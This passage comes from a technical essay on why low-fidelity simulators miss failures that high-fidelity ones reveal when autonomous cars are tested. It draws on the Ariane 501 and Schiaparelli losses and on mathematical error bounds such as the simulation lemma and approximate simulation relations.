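The gaps widen with speed. At 20 m/s the car moves 10 m between checks, and lofi misses half of the alignments. At 30 m/s it misses two thirds, and the nearest lofi failure can be 5 m away, which may not count as close. Brief contacts are also easier to miss. If the pedestrian touches the car's path for only 0.1 seconds, checks every 0.5 seconds miss the contact 80% of the time.

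Programmers call this problem *tunnelling*. *Efficient n-to-n Collision Detection for Space Debris using 4D AABB Trees* (2019) distinguishes between checking for collisions in continuous time and checking only at fixed time steps, which can let fast objects pass through each other. One remedy is to calculate the time of the next impact. TITAN, the simulation program in *Uncertainty Quantification Study of a Re-entry Breakup* (2026), does this for the debris of a spacecraft that breaks up in the atmosphere. It also limits each time step to the time the fastest object needs to cross the length of the smallest one. At the crosswalk, this limit would be about 0.045 seconds, less than half the time step of the *high-fidelity* simulator in the case study.

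A simulator can also get the motion right but misreport whether a collision occurred. To find crashes that CARLA's collision detector does not report, *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the three-dimensional boxes around two objects overlapped. In one run, the corner of a car hits the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocks it over, but the detector does not report the crash. It does report another crash in which the positions and speeds are almost the same.

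A small change to the scenario also reveals this kind of miss. But CARLA often serves as the high-fidelity simulator, as it did for Sorokin and colleagues. If a low-fidelity simulator correctly registered the bicycle crash that CARLA misses, a comparison with CARLA would label the crash a spurious failure.

### Too rare: a failure that lofi makes improbable

A low-fidelity simulator may be able to produce a failure only under conditions so unusual that nobody looks for them. Suppose the car in the high-fidelity simulator hits the pedestrian after a single disturbance of two standard deviations, because its detection is slow and leaves little room for error. In the low-fidelity simulator, the car has perfect detection and hits the pedestrian only after a disturbance of five standard deviations. If disturbances are normally distributed, the larger disturbance is about 36,000 times less probable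 than the smaller one.

Adaptive stress testing would therefore return almost any other lofi failure before this one, and an engineer who saw it would be inclined to dismiss it as unrealistic. But a backward search starting from it could well replace the improbable disturbance and arrive at the ordinary hifi failure.

Engineers can sometimes recover such failures by allowing a wider range in lofi than in hifi. In the example with a minimum distance of 13 m, they could let the lofi search include pedestrians who step out at 10 m, then require the hifi search to end at 13 m or more. The drawback is that more of the lofi failures will not lead to failures in hifi. For the same reason, a low probability in lofi is weak evidence that a failure is improbable in hifi.

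### Mechanism absent: Ariane 501

In some cases, widening the range does not help. Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 50 m at 25 m/s. Following the bend requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R, or 12.5 m/s². Ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide about 9 m/s², so the hifi car slides out of its lane. The lofi car uses a kinematic bicycle model, which does not model tyre forces. If the software chooses the right steering angle, the lofi car follows the bend at 25 m/s, and it would also do so at 250 m/s. Both simulators include the bend and the speed, but lofi has nothing that could make the car slide. Similarly, Beard and Baheri's lofi grid has nothing that could hold an agent back in a puddle.

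The lofi car might still leave its lane for another reason, such as a planner that misjudges the bend. If it does so at a similar speed, a search could reach the skid by luck. "Mechanism absent" therefore means that lofi cannot produce the failure through the same cause. Engineers can establish this by reading the model's equations, but not from an unsuccessful search. For example, in a scenario where another car cuts in, Sorokin and colleagues searched only in lofi and found no failure that also occurred in hifi, but they reran the lofi failures unchanged and did not search around them.

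The best-documented example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which works out the rocket's orientation and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers.

The software in this unit converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The conversion was part of a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where the number stayed below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as quickly, so the number became too large and the backup unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated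 the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Before the flight, engineers had run many *closed-loop* simulations, in which the computer's commands move a simulated rocket and that movement determines what the computer receives next. Much of the equipment in these tests was real, but software modules stood in for the two inertial units. The tests included the planned Ariane 5 trajectory and many degraded versions of it. But the modules did not run the real units' code, which contained the faulty conversion, so no simulated trajectory could have triggered that fault.

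The tests of the inertial unit on its own had the opposite gap. They ran the real code, but not on the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the project's partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. The failure therefore lay outside the range the tests permitted. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that feeding the unit simulated signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. So the same failure can fall into either case, depending on which test set-up we compare with the flight.

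The classification is debatable even for the closed-loop tests, because they included simulated equipment failures. An engineer could presumably have switched off both simulated units at once and watched the rocket lose control, which would have been a low-fidelity failure with much the same consequences. But Ariane's designers thought of failures as random hardware faults, which made a double failure look extremely improbable. If each unit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at a random moment in a 40-second period, both would fail within 0.05 seconds of each other about once in 40 billion flights. The failure could therefore be classified as too rare, but "mechanism absent" is still the better description, because entering a double failure by hand would not reveal the trajectory that would cause it.

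The engineers had first planned to include the real units and feed them computed signals. They dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the electronics could not produce signals precise enough to test the rocket's navigation, and partly because each unit worked in 1-millisecond cycles while the test facility worked in 6-millisecond cycles. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it "clearly better to compromise on accuracy" to test the whole system. By its account, a set-up with less accurate signals and the real code could have revealed the failure, which the more accurate simulated units could not reveal however many trajectories the engineers tried. Fidelity can mean numerical accuracy or inclusion of the part that fails, and improving one can reduce the other.

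### Schiaparelli: a wrong constant

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars on 19 October 2016 to a failure that is harder to classify. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the inquiry's findings.

When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure. The unit set a flag to indicate *saturation*, meaning that its reading had reached the maximum. While the flag was set, the guidance software calculated as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. This made the estimate of the lander's orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

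The software then calculated the altitude by multiplying the radar's distance measurement by the cosine of the lander's angle from the vertical. The cosine is negative beyond 90 degrees, so the calculated altitude was below ground. The software released the parachute, ran the thrusters for three seconds and switched them off at a height of about 3.7 km. The lander hit the surface at roughly 150 m/s.

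In flight, the flag lasted far longer than the 15 milliseconds the engineers expected. Nobody had recorded its duration when the unit was delivered or tested the unit's behavior in saturation afterwards. As a rough illustration, if the maximum rate is 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds of false rotation adds about 2 degrees of error, while an error of 165 degrees takes 1.1 seconds to build up. The inquiry judged that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

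The crash best fits the "too rare" case, in the sense that it lay outside the permitted range. The faulty rule was part of the guidance method, and the crash required only a different value for one number, which the engineers treated as known and did not vary. With the flag at 15 milliseconds, pushing the estimate past 90 degrees would take about 40 saturations, all in the same direction. The lander swung about 2.5 times per second, so at one saturation per swing this would take 16 seconds of violent motion, but the real motion mostly died down soon after the parachute inflated.

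This classification assumes that the engineers could have made the flag last longer in their simulator. If the duration was fixed in the code, or if the simulated unit never raised a flag, the mechanism was absent and no simulated descent could have failed this way. Including the real unit would have avoided the question, as with Ariane. The engineers had one on their test bench but could not feed simulated motion into it, so they used it only to check its electrical connections and the signs of its signals.

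### Inexpressible: one lofi scenario, two hifi verdicts

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 13 m ahead of the car in two runs that differ only in the pedestrian's coat. In the first run, the coat is pale and reflects laser light well, so the software detects the pedestrian after 0.1 seconds. The car needs 11.6 m to stop, and the run passes. In the second, the coat is dark and reflects less, so detection takes 0.5 seconds. The car then needs 16.1 m to stop, and the run fails.

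A lofi simulator that gives the software the pedestrian's true position does not represent coats, so both hifi scenarios map to the same lofi scenario, m(x, z₁) = m(x, z₂), even though their hifi verdicts differ. A pass in lofi misses the failure with the dark coat, and a failure in lofi is spurious for the light coat. A more accurate brake model or a shorter time step would not help, because a lofi simulator that gives one verdict for both hifi scenarios must be wrong about one of them.

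One real example is the DART spacecraft, which was to approach another satellite without help from the ground in April 2005. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, it performed as planned for the first eight hours, although ground staff noticed navigation problems, but it did not complete the mission. SpaceNews reported that DART's GPS receiver misstated its velocity by about 0.6 m/s, while the receiver model that engineers used in testing assumed perfect velocity measurements. Left uncorrected, an error of 0.6 m/s grows to 36 m in a minute. Tests with that model could not distinguish an approach with the error from one without it.

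By the same account, the error would have been harmless if DART's software had properly allowed for it. The fault was in the software, and the missing variable hid it.

### An omitted variable is not always a needed one

A failure can have a lofi counterpart even when its scenario includes something that lofi leaves out. In the LiDAR case study of Koren and colleagues, the lofi simulator had no LiDAR noise, yet its failure led to a hifi failure, apparently because the pedestrian's movement had come close to causing a collision even without the noise.

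The dark coat shows why this can happen. Low-fidelity simulation cannot represent the high-fidelity failure at 13 m, but the low-fidelity car fails if the pedestrian steps out at 10.5 m. The difference is 2.5 m, so with r at 3 m, the failure has a counterpart. The car already had little room to stop at 13 m and the coat made this worse, but with slightly less room the car fails even without the coat.

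Now suppose the coat is so dark that the software never detects the pedestrian, who is standing in the lane 60 m ahead. The hifi car does not brake. The lofi car stops with nearly 50 m to spare, and if only the distance changed, the pedestrian would have to be 49.5 m closer for it to fail. The hifi failure therefore requires the coat. Lofi omits the same variable in both examples, so engineers cannot tell from a list of what a simulator leaves out which failures lack a counterpart.

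Engineers can test whether a failure needs the omitted variable without running the low-fidelity simulator. They take a high-fidelity failure (x, z), set the omitted variable z to the value that the low-fidelity simulator implicitly assumes, and search in high fidelity for a failure near x. If the original scenario still fails, the variable is irrelevant to that failure. If only a neighbouring scenario fails, the variable moves the boundary between passing and failing. If nothing nearby fails, the failure needs the variable. A failure that doesn't need the variable may still lack a low-fidelity counterpart, because the two simulators can differ in other ways that matter.

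The value that low-fidelity simulation assumes for an omitted variable is often easy to find. For sensor noise it is zero, and for DART's receiver it was a perfect velocity. For tyre grip it is infinity, since a kinematic car can take any bend at any speed. The tyre example also shows that whether a failure counts as an absent mechanism or an inexpressible scenario depends on which conditions the high-fidelity scenarios vary. If every high-fidelity run takes place on the same dry road, engineers will see the skid as a missing mechanism. If the scenarios include ice, the skid on ice differs from a harmless run on a dry road only in a variable that the low-fidelity simulation omits. The test for need works the same way in both cases.

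A variable that both simulators share can sometimes stand in for one that the low-fidelity simulator omits. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) includes a task with three simulators of increasing fidelity, which model no wind, one source of wind, and two sources of wind. If a gust early in the run pushes the vehicle sideways, a windless run that starts with some sideways speed may fail in much the same way. If the gust comes in the last second, changing the starting speed is a poor substitute, because the controller has had time to correct for it by then.

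Besides lacking the true duration of the flag, Schiaparelli's simulations used an ESA parachute model that did not include area pulsing. When a parachute opens at supersonic speed, its area pulses as it inflates, and this shakes the vehicle below. The inquiry found that the pulsing could explain the high rotation rates by itself. Simulations by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with a more detailed model produced many descents in which the sensor would have saturated.

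But the crash might have happened even without the pulsing. ESA's simulations before the flight had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second without it, and Tolker-Nielsen calls the engineers' margin above this figure clearly inadequate. The long flag was necessary for the crash, if the inquiry is right that the lander would probably have survived the same descent with a short one. A better parachute model alone would therefore have shown more saturations but probably no crash. Its main benefit might have been to prompt someone to check how long the flag lasted.

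What a simulator must represent to reproduce a failure also depends on the system under test and the purpose of the test. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test autonomous vehicles, described a simulator as adequate for planning and control but possibly unsuitable for perception or hardware timing. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly found that using a real vehicle corrected errors in the vehicle's movement but not in perception.

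The distinction matters when engineers use agreement between simulators to filter their results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators it compares. This rule is reasonable there because the definition requires the simulators to have equivalent capabilities. Applied to a lofi and a hifi simulator, it would discard every failure that lofi misses, including those that expose a real defect and need a variable that only hifi has.

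## When a bound on model error guarantees that no failure is missed

A pass in lofi can rule out a failure in hifi only if engineers know how much the two simulators can differ. Several mathematical results use a bound on the difference between two models to bound the failures that one of them can miss. These results measure the difference in various ways, and each rests on an assumption that a pair of driving simulators may not satisfy.

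### Differences in probability

From any state, a simulator with random disturbances gives each possible next state a probability. The *total variation distance* between two such sets of probabilities is the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. If the distance is 0.001 and the lofi car has a 2% chance of crossing the lane marking in the next step, the hifi car has a chance between 1.9% and 2.1%.

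The *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, extends this from one step to a whole run. Kearns and Singh published the original version in 2002. The lemma gives an additive bound. If the total variation distance is at most e in every state, the probabilities of failure within T steps differ by at most Te.

If the two simulators run side by side with shared random numbers, so that they produce the same next state as often as possible, they diverge at each step with probability at most e. Runs that never diverge have the same verdict, so the failure probabilities differ by at most the probability of diverging, which is at most 1 − (1 − e)^T over T steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived their bound from this kind of overlap. With e = 0.001 and T = 50, 1 − (1 − e)^T is 4.9%, almost the same as Te = 5%. Over 2,000 steps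 it is 86%, while Te is 2, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

A limit of 5% is informative about a failure that happens in one run out of three, but if the failure happens once in a million lofi runs, the limit allows it to be 50,000 times as common in hifi. To guarantee that the hifi rate is at most double the lofi rate, the limit Te can be at most one in a million, so e can be at most 2 in 100 million. Confirming with 95% confidence that an event is rarer than this requires about 150 million steps without seeing it. At the speed of the DriveSim case study, nearly 9 seconds per step, this would take more than 40 years for a single starting state.

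The additive bound cannot be tightened, because Lobel and Parr found a pair of models that reaches it exactly. In one model, the system stays in its first state forever, and in the other, it leaves with probability e at every step. The first could be a lofi car that cannot skid and the second a hifi car with a small chance of skidding, so the lemma's worst case is a mechanism missing from the lofi model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the bound is tight, improvements have to come from training simulators towards a different objective.

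Total variation is also a poor measure of model error for cars. If one simulator puts the car at exactly 20.00 m and the other at exactly 20.01 m, the total variation distance between the two predictions is 1, the largest possible value, although the positions differ by only a centimetre. Random motion helps only slightly. If both simulators add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm to the car's position, their average positions must agree to within 0.025 mm for e to be 0.001.

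### Ratios of probabilities

The additive bound allows the same error for common and rare events. A limit on the *ratio* of the probabilities shrinks with the event. Suppose that every possible next state is at most exp(h) times as probable in hifi as in lofi. A sequence of T steps is then at most exp(hT) times as probable, and so is the whole set of sequences that end in failure:

P(failure in hifi) ≤ exp(hT) × P(failure in lofi).

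If h = 0.01, a pedestrian who hesitates 10% of the time in lofi hesitates at most 10.1% of the time in hifi. Over 50 steps the factor is exp(0.5), or 1.65, so a failure with a probability of one in a million in lofi has a probability of at most 1.65 in a million in hifi. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) states the general version of this bound, in which the largest likelihood ratio limits the error for every event.

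This guarantee would give engineers what they need, but its condition can hold only if lofi can produce every event that hifi can, which is what they are trying to find out. If a skid has zero probability in lofi and a nonzero probability in hifi, the ratio is infinite and no value of h satisfies the condition.

*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) makes the assumption explicit by requiring two models to allow exactly the same transitions. It shows that its continuity result fails without this requirement, using the same kind of leak as Lobel and Parr. One system never leaves its first state, and the other leaves with probability ε per step. However small ε is, the second system eventually leaves with probability 1. With ε = 0.001, it has a 5% chance of leaving within 50 steps and a 99% chance within 5,000.

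Chatterjee argues that the requirement is realistic in many cases, because designers typically know which variables can change at each step and lack only the exact probabilities. This is plausible for two simulators that differ in how much noise they add to a sensor. The requirement did not hold for Ariane 501, where the modules that replaced the inertial units in simulation had no transition from a high horizontal velocity to a shutdown. Even when the requirement holds, Chatterjee's bound on the difference in long-run probabilities grows exponentially with the number of states. The bound is (1 + r)^(2n) − 1, where r is the largest relative difference between transition probabilities and n is the number of states. With r = 1%, it exceeds 100% at 35 states, and a driving simulator has far more states than that.

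The largest ratio can also be infinite when the mismatch is mild. Suppose a sensor error has a normal distribution in both simulators, but its average in hifi is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. Both simulators allow every error, yet the ratio grows without limit for larger and larger errors. Dupuis and colleagues derived intermediate bounds that use an average of powers of the ratio in place of its maximum. For a shift of δ standard deviations at each of T steps and a lofi failure probability p, choosing the best power gives

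P(failure in hifi) ≤ exp(−(√(−log p) − δ√(T/2))²),

as long as the first square root is the larger one. With p at one in a million, δ = 0.1 and T = 50, the hifi probability is at most 32 in a million. The worst failure of this kind actually reaches about 26 in a million, so the bound is not far off. With δ = 0.01, it falls to 1.45 in a million. For simulators that differ only in their noise, this is a useful guarantee. It fails in the same way as the simpler one if hifi allows an event that lofi does not.

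### Distances between runs

Another approach compares positions instead of probabilities. Engineers run both simulators on the same scenario with the same disturbances. Suppose they know that, at every moment, the gap between the car and the pedestrian differs by at most d between the two runs. When the hifi car hits the pedestrian, its gap is zero, so the lofi gap at that moment is at most d. Every hifi collision is therefore either a collision in lofi or a *near miss*, a run that passes but comes within d of a collision.

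If engineers count every low-fidelity run that comes within the error bound d of a collision as a failure, no run that passes in low fidelity will collide in high fidelity. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, state the same idea as a safety condition. The detailed system is safe if every state the simple system can reach is further than d from the unsafe region. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) relies on the same argument.

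In the braking example, the half-second detection delay carries the hifi car 5.6 m further, so d is 5.6 m. When the pedestrian steps out 13 m ahead, the lofi car stops 2.5 m short, which is a near miss within d. The wider requirement catches this missed failure and all the others, which occur when the pedestrian steps out between 10.5 and 16.1 m ahead.

The number of these near misses that are harmless in hifi depends on the omitted variables, because d has to cover all their values. If most pedestrians wear pale coats, most of the near misses are harmless. To cover a coat so dark that the software never detects the pedestrian, d would have to be 49.5 m. Nearly every lofi run would then be a near miss, so the lofi simulator would no longer narrow down which runs to check in hifi.

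Small errors can also add up to a large d. Suppose the two models disagree by at most g per step when they start from the same state, and each step multiplies an existing difference by at most A. The difference after k + 1 steps is then at most A times the difference after k steps, plus g. Starting from zero, after T steps this gives

d ≤ g(1 + A + A² + … + A^(T−1)) = g(A^T − 1)/(A − 1).

With g = 0.01 m and T = 50, the result depends heavily on A:

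| Amplification per step (A) | Largest difference after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.18 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m |
| 1.05 | 2.1 m |
| 1.10 | 11.6 m |

A can be below 1 when a controller keeps steering the car back to its planned path, but if A is above 1, differences compound. The same value of A must hold in every state, and a threshold can make it very large, as when the software ignores a pedestrian until they step off the kerb.

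Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, state that the *robustness* of a given scenario changes by at most a constant times the change in the simulator's fidelity settings. Robustness is a score that is positive when a run satisfies the requirement and negative when it fails. But their proof takes this limit from an earlier theorem, which assumes it only for changes in the scenario, with the fidelity settings fixed. The claim is plausible for a setting such as the size of a rounding error, but adding tyres to a model that has none is a single jump, and nothing in the proof limits its effect on robustness.

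### How engineers can find the distance

One source of d is a proof about the two models' equations. Girard and Pappas define an *approximate simulation relation*, where "simulation" means that one system can imitate another. The relation pairs states of the detailed system with states of the simple one so that the outputs of paired states are within d of each other. Whenever the detailed system moves from a paired state, the simple system must be able to move, under the same input, to a state that forms another valid pair. If every starting state of the detailed system has a partner, then for every run of the detailed system, the simple system has a run whose output always stays within d of the detailed system's output.

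The smallest such d is hard to compute, so Girard and Pappas also use functions that bound it from above, much as engineers use energy-like functions to prove that a system is stable. Finding such a function requires the equations of both systems, which is a serious obstacle when the hifi simulator contains a game engine and a neural network that detects pedestrians.

Some versions of the method also exclude lofi models that lack a mechanism the hifi model has. A *hybrid automaton* is a model that follows different equations in different modes, such as gripping and skidding, and jumps between them. In *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012), two hybrid automata can stand in the approximate relation only if they have the same modes and jumps. A lofi car without a skidding mode fails this condition if the hifi car has one, so there is no need to measure the distance between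 them.

*Conformance testing* replaces the proof with a search. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, run two versions of a system from the same starting state with the same inputs and look for a pair of runs that differ by more than a chosen amount. The method needs only the outputs, so it works on software whose code the testers cannot see. One example is a car engine's air-fuel controller, which engineers had simplified for formal analysis.

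The comparison allows a tolerance τ in time as well as a tolerance in the output, because two systems can do the same thing at slightly different moments. A car at 11.2 m/s that matches its low-fidelity counterpart to within 0.1 seconds can still be 1.1 m away from it at any given instant, so engineers have to add that distance to d when checking for collisions.

If the search finds a pair of runs that differ by more than d, the proposed d is wrong. If it finds none, d may still be too small, and Abbas and colleagues call their method best effort, with probabilistic guarantees. Suppose engineers draw 300 scenarios at random and all 300 pairs of runs stay within d. They can then be 95% confident that at most about 1% of scenarios exceed it. A failure that occurs once in a million runs could be among that 1%. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need about 3 million hifi runs,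 all within d of their lofi counterparts. That many random hifi runs would produce such a failure three times on average, even without using lofi.

Other researchers extend measurements to states they have not tested. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network to estimate the gap between a mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator, and give a guarantee for the whole state space. Their examples are a pendulum and a wheeled robot. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a similar guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

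The 2026 bound depends on a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a quantity can change between states. If engineers measure the gap at speeds 0.1 m/s apart, and it changes by at most 2 m for each m/s, then between measurements it can exceed the nearest measured value by no more than 0.1 m. But in a bend with a radius of 50 m, a car with 9 m/s² of grip holds its lane at 21 m/s and slides at 22 m/s. Engineers who tested only up to 21 m/s would estimate a small constant and miss the jump just above that speed.

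### Models that err towards failure

The bounds so far limit the size of the lofi model's errors, but limiting their direction is enough to avoid missing failures. A lofi model that can do everything the hifi model can, and possibly more, is a sound *over-approximation*. If it never fails, the hifi model never fails either, though the lofi model's extra behaviour can produce spurious failures.

At the crosswalk, engineers could replace perfect detection with a delay of anywhere from 0 to 0.5 seconds. The lofi model would then compute everywhere the car might stop, from 10.5 to 16.1 m ahead. If the pedestrian steps out at 13 m, some of these runs fail, so the scenario counts as a failure even though a pedestrian in a pale coat would be safe. If the pedestrian steps out at 20 m, every run passes, and no hifi run with a delay of up to 0.5 seconds can fail either.

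*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) shows how to build models of this kind from measurements. The method adds uncertain quantities to an ordinary model and looks for small ranges for them that still let the model's predictions enclose all the recorded outputs. On a test bench for car brakes, one model covered all the operating conditions and hardware variants. The method also worked for a hydraulic unit whose inner workings the engineers treated as unknown.

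They also prove that the property still holds when engineers connect such models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. If a simulator has six parts and each comes in three versions, engineers can analyse 18 models separately instead of 729 combinations.

The guarantee is again only as good as the data. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls such enclosure necessary and sufficient for transferring safety from a model to its target, but notes that samples can check it but not prove it in general. Lützow and colleagues add a statistical guarantee for new cases. For Schiaparelli, a model that let the saturation flag last from 0 to 15 milliseconds would have enclosed everything the engineers expected and still passed the landing as safe, because that range was too narrow.

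When an over-approximation produces too many spurious failures, engineers can sharpen it step by step. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a standard technique in formal verification, works as follows:

1. Check the simple model exhaustively. If nothing fails, the detailed model is safe.
2. If something fails, test whether the detailed model can reproduce it. If it can, the failure is real.
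3. If it cannot, add just enough detail to the simple model to exclude that failure, and start again.

In the crosswalk example, step 3 might add coat colour and give pale coats a delay of at most 0.1 seconds. Step 2 resembles how Koren and colleagues carry a lofi failure into hifi. Unlike in their method, finding no failures in step 1 proves that the detailed model has none, because the simple model encloses it at every stage.

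Reinforcement learning with several simulators relies on a similar one-sided condition. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, Cutler, Walsh and How (2014) trained a program to drive a remote-controlled car, using simple simulators to reduce the number of trials with the real one. The *value* of an action is the total reward expected from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. An action's value in a simple simulator may be too high, but it must not be too low by more than a tolerance β. Cutler and colleagues define the fidelity of a simulator that violates this condition as minus infinity.

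The learner discards actions that look bad in the low-fidelity simulator, which saves effort when the error bound holds. In one example with five actions, the learner needed 40 trials in the most detailed of three simulators, compared with 100 when it used that simulator alone. But if the low-fidelity simulator underestimates the value of the best action, the learner may never try that action in high fidelity.

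Cutler and colleagues consider the condition fairly common in practice. In their simplest simulator every manoeuvre works perfectly, so aggressive driving looks better than it is, and trials on the real car later correct this. In a search for failures, however, the learner is an adversary rewarded for making the car fail, so the same simulator makes its options look worse than they are.

Suppose a wet bend makes the car skid 90% of the time in the high-fidelity simulator but never in the low-fidelity one. If the error bound β is 0.1, the adversary uses 10% as the upper limit on the bend's high-fidelity failure rate. If it has another disturbance that causes failures 60% of the time, it never tries the bend. A large enough β would prevent this but make the low-fidelity results less useful.

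### Which conditions driving simulators meet

None of these works checks its condition on a pair of simulators for a complete driverless car. The pairs in Koren and colleagues' case studies show how demanding the conditions are. In the pair that differs least, the low-fidelity simulator only rounds every quantity to one decimal place, so each step can shift a position by up to 0.05 m. Over 50 steps with an amplification of 1.05, the margin bound is 10.5 m, which is as long as the car's whole stopping distance. The real difference is probably much smaller because rounding errors partly cancel, but the worst-case formula does not account for this.

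The simulator pairs that matter more in practice do not meet these conditions. A kinematic car model never skids, so its likelihood ratio against a model with tyres is infinite, and d grows for as long as the skid lasts. A simulator with perfect detection leaves out failures caused by missed detections, so it is not an over-approximation. A lofi simulator that produces many spurious failures can still miss real ones, because it can be too harsh in one respect and too lenient in another. Sound over-approximations are also rare in industry. Abbas and colleagues wrote in 2014 that common design tools seldom supported models with a range of possible behaviours, and that engineers built chains of deterministic models instead.

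If repeated runs of the same scenario diverge in the high-fidelity simulator, the error bound d has to allow for that spread, however accurate the low-fidelity model is. Chance and colleagues found such divergence in CARLA, with a spread of up to 59 cm in their tests.

A narrower guarantee is more realistic. Engineers could restrict the claim to dry roads and to bends that need well under 9 m/s² of grip, where a kinematic car and a detailed one might stay close together. They could then give the lofi simulator a range of detection delays and search it for near misses. If the search covered the whole range of scenarios and found none, it would rule out hifi failures within those limits, provided that detection never takes longer than the engineers allowed. The lofi simulator cannot provide evidence for that last condition because it contains no detector.

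## Whether these failures are extreme versions of small dynamics mismatches

In the braking example, a half-second delay turned lofi passes into hifi collisions, and each of those collisions had a lofi failure within 6 m. It is tempting to think that all missed failures are like this. On that view, the two simulators differ slightly, the difference grows during the run, and a careful search around lofi near misses will sooner or later find every hifi failure. As an argument, this *continuity view* has three premises:

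1. A lofi simulator is the hifi simulator with some settings fixed or simplified.
2. Engineers can vary those settings gradually.
3. Outcomes vary gradually with the settings.

The conclusion is that every hifi failure connects to a lofi failure or near miss.

This doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. In the case of the pedestrian in a dark coat who stands in the lane 60 m ahead of the car, each extra second of detection delay brings the car 11.2 m closer before it brakes, and the car hits the pedestrian once the delay exceeds 4.4 seconds. The lofi car, which has no delay, stops 49.5 m short. The outcome changes gradually between the two runs, but the lofi run is nowhere near a collision. A near miss is guaranteed only if the total change is also small, and driving simulators seldom satisfy that kind of error bound.

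The premises do support the weaker but still useful conclusion that engineers who raised the fidelity gradually would see the safety margin shrink before the car failed. If any premise is false, a failure may appear without warning.

### Simplifications as settings

The argument for treating lofi as a special case of hifi is strongest for perception. A simulator that gives the driving software the pedestrian's exact position resembles a detailed one with its sensor noise set to zero, and Koren and colleagues replayed their lofi failure in the LiDAR simulator with that setting. A hifi simulator can sometimes also reproduce the absence of a module by changing a parameter. In another of their simulator pairs, the lofi version lacked an alpha-beta filter, which predicts the pedestrian's position and then moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new measurement. With α set to 1,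 the position estimate equals the measurement, as if there were no filter.

However, a detector with zero noise can still miss a pedestrian. The simulated LiDAR had 30 beams covering 180 degrees. If the beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams were nearly 5 m apart at a distance of 45 m, so a pedestrian could stand between two and reflect nothing. A defender of the continuity view can answer that the number of beams is also a setting, and that with enough beams, no noise and no delay, the detector comes arbitrarily close to perfect.

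This answer works less well for things that the simulation leaves out entirely. A second car has no setting that means "not there", although placing it 10 km away has much the same effect. The modules that simulated Ariane 501's inertial units had no setting that would have made them run the real units' code.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, distinguish uncertainty about parameters, where a model has the right equations but perhaps the wrong parameter values, from *structural model error*, where no parameter values would make the model right. Setting tyre grip to infinity may reduce a detailed car model to a kinematic one, but the kinematic model has no grip setting to lower, so engineers who search in lofi cannot recover the missing tyre behaviour by adjusting the lofi parameters.

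Engineers can always construct a setting that moves gradually between two simulators, provided both describe the world with the same variables. At each step, they compute the next state in both simulators and take a weighted average, with a weight of 0 for pure lofi and 1 for pure hifi. This makes the first premise true however unrelated the simulators' failures are, so it gives no information about those failures. The averaging would not work for the LiDAR pair, whose simulators had different variables. The adversary controlled a different number of disturbances in each, so Koren and colleagues could not load the network they had trained in lofi into hifi.

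### Differences that come in steps

Many differences between simulators are matters of degree. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) sorts the causes of poor transfer into physics, sensing and execution, which includes scheduling and latency. It recommends measuring how performance changes as delay and noise increase, which assumes that engineers can increase them gradually.

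Two events happen in one order or the other, so a slight change in delay can leave the planner working from different information. Suppose the planning module reads the latest detections every 100 milliseconds. A detection that arrives after 99 milliseconds is in time, but one that arrives after 101 has to wait for the next cycle, during which the car travels another 1.1 m. Programmers call this a *race*, because the result depends on which process finishes first.

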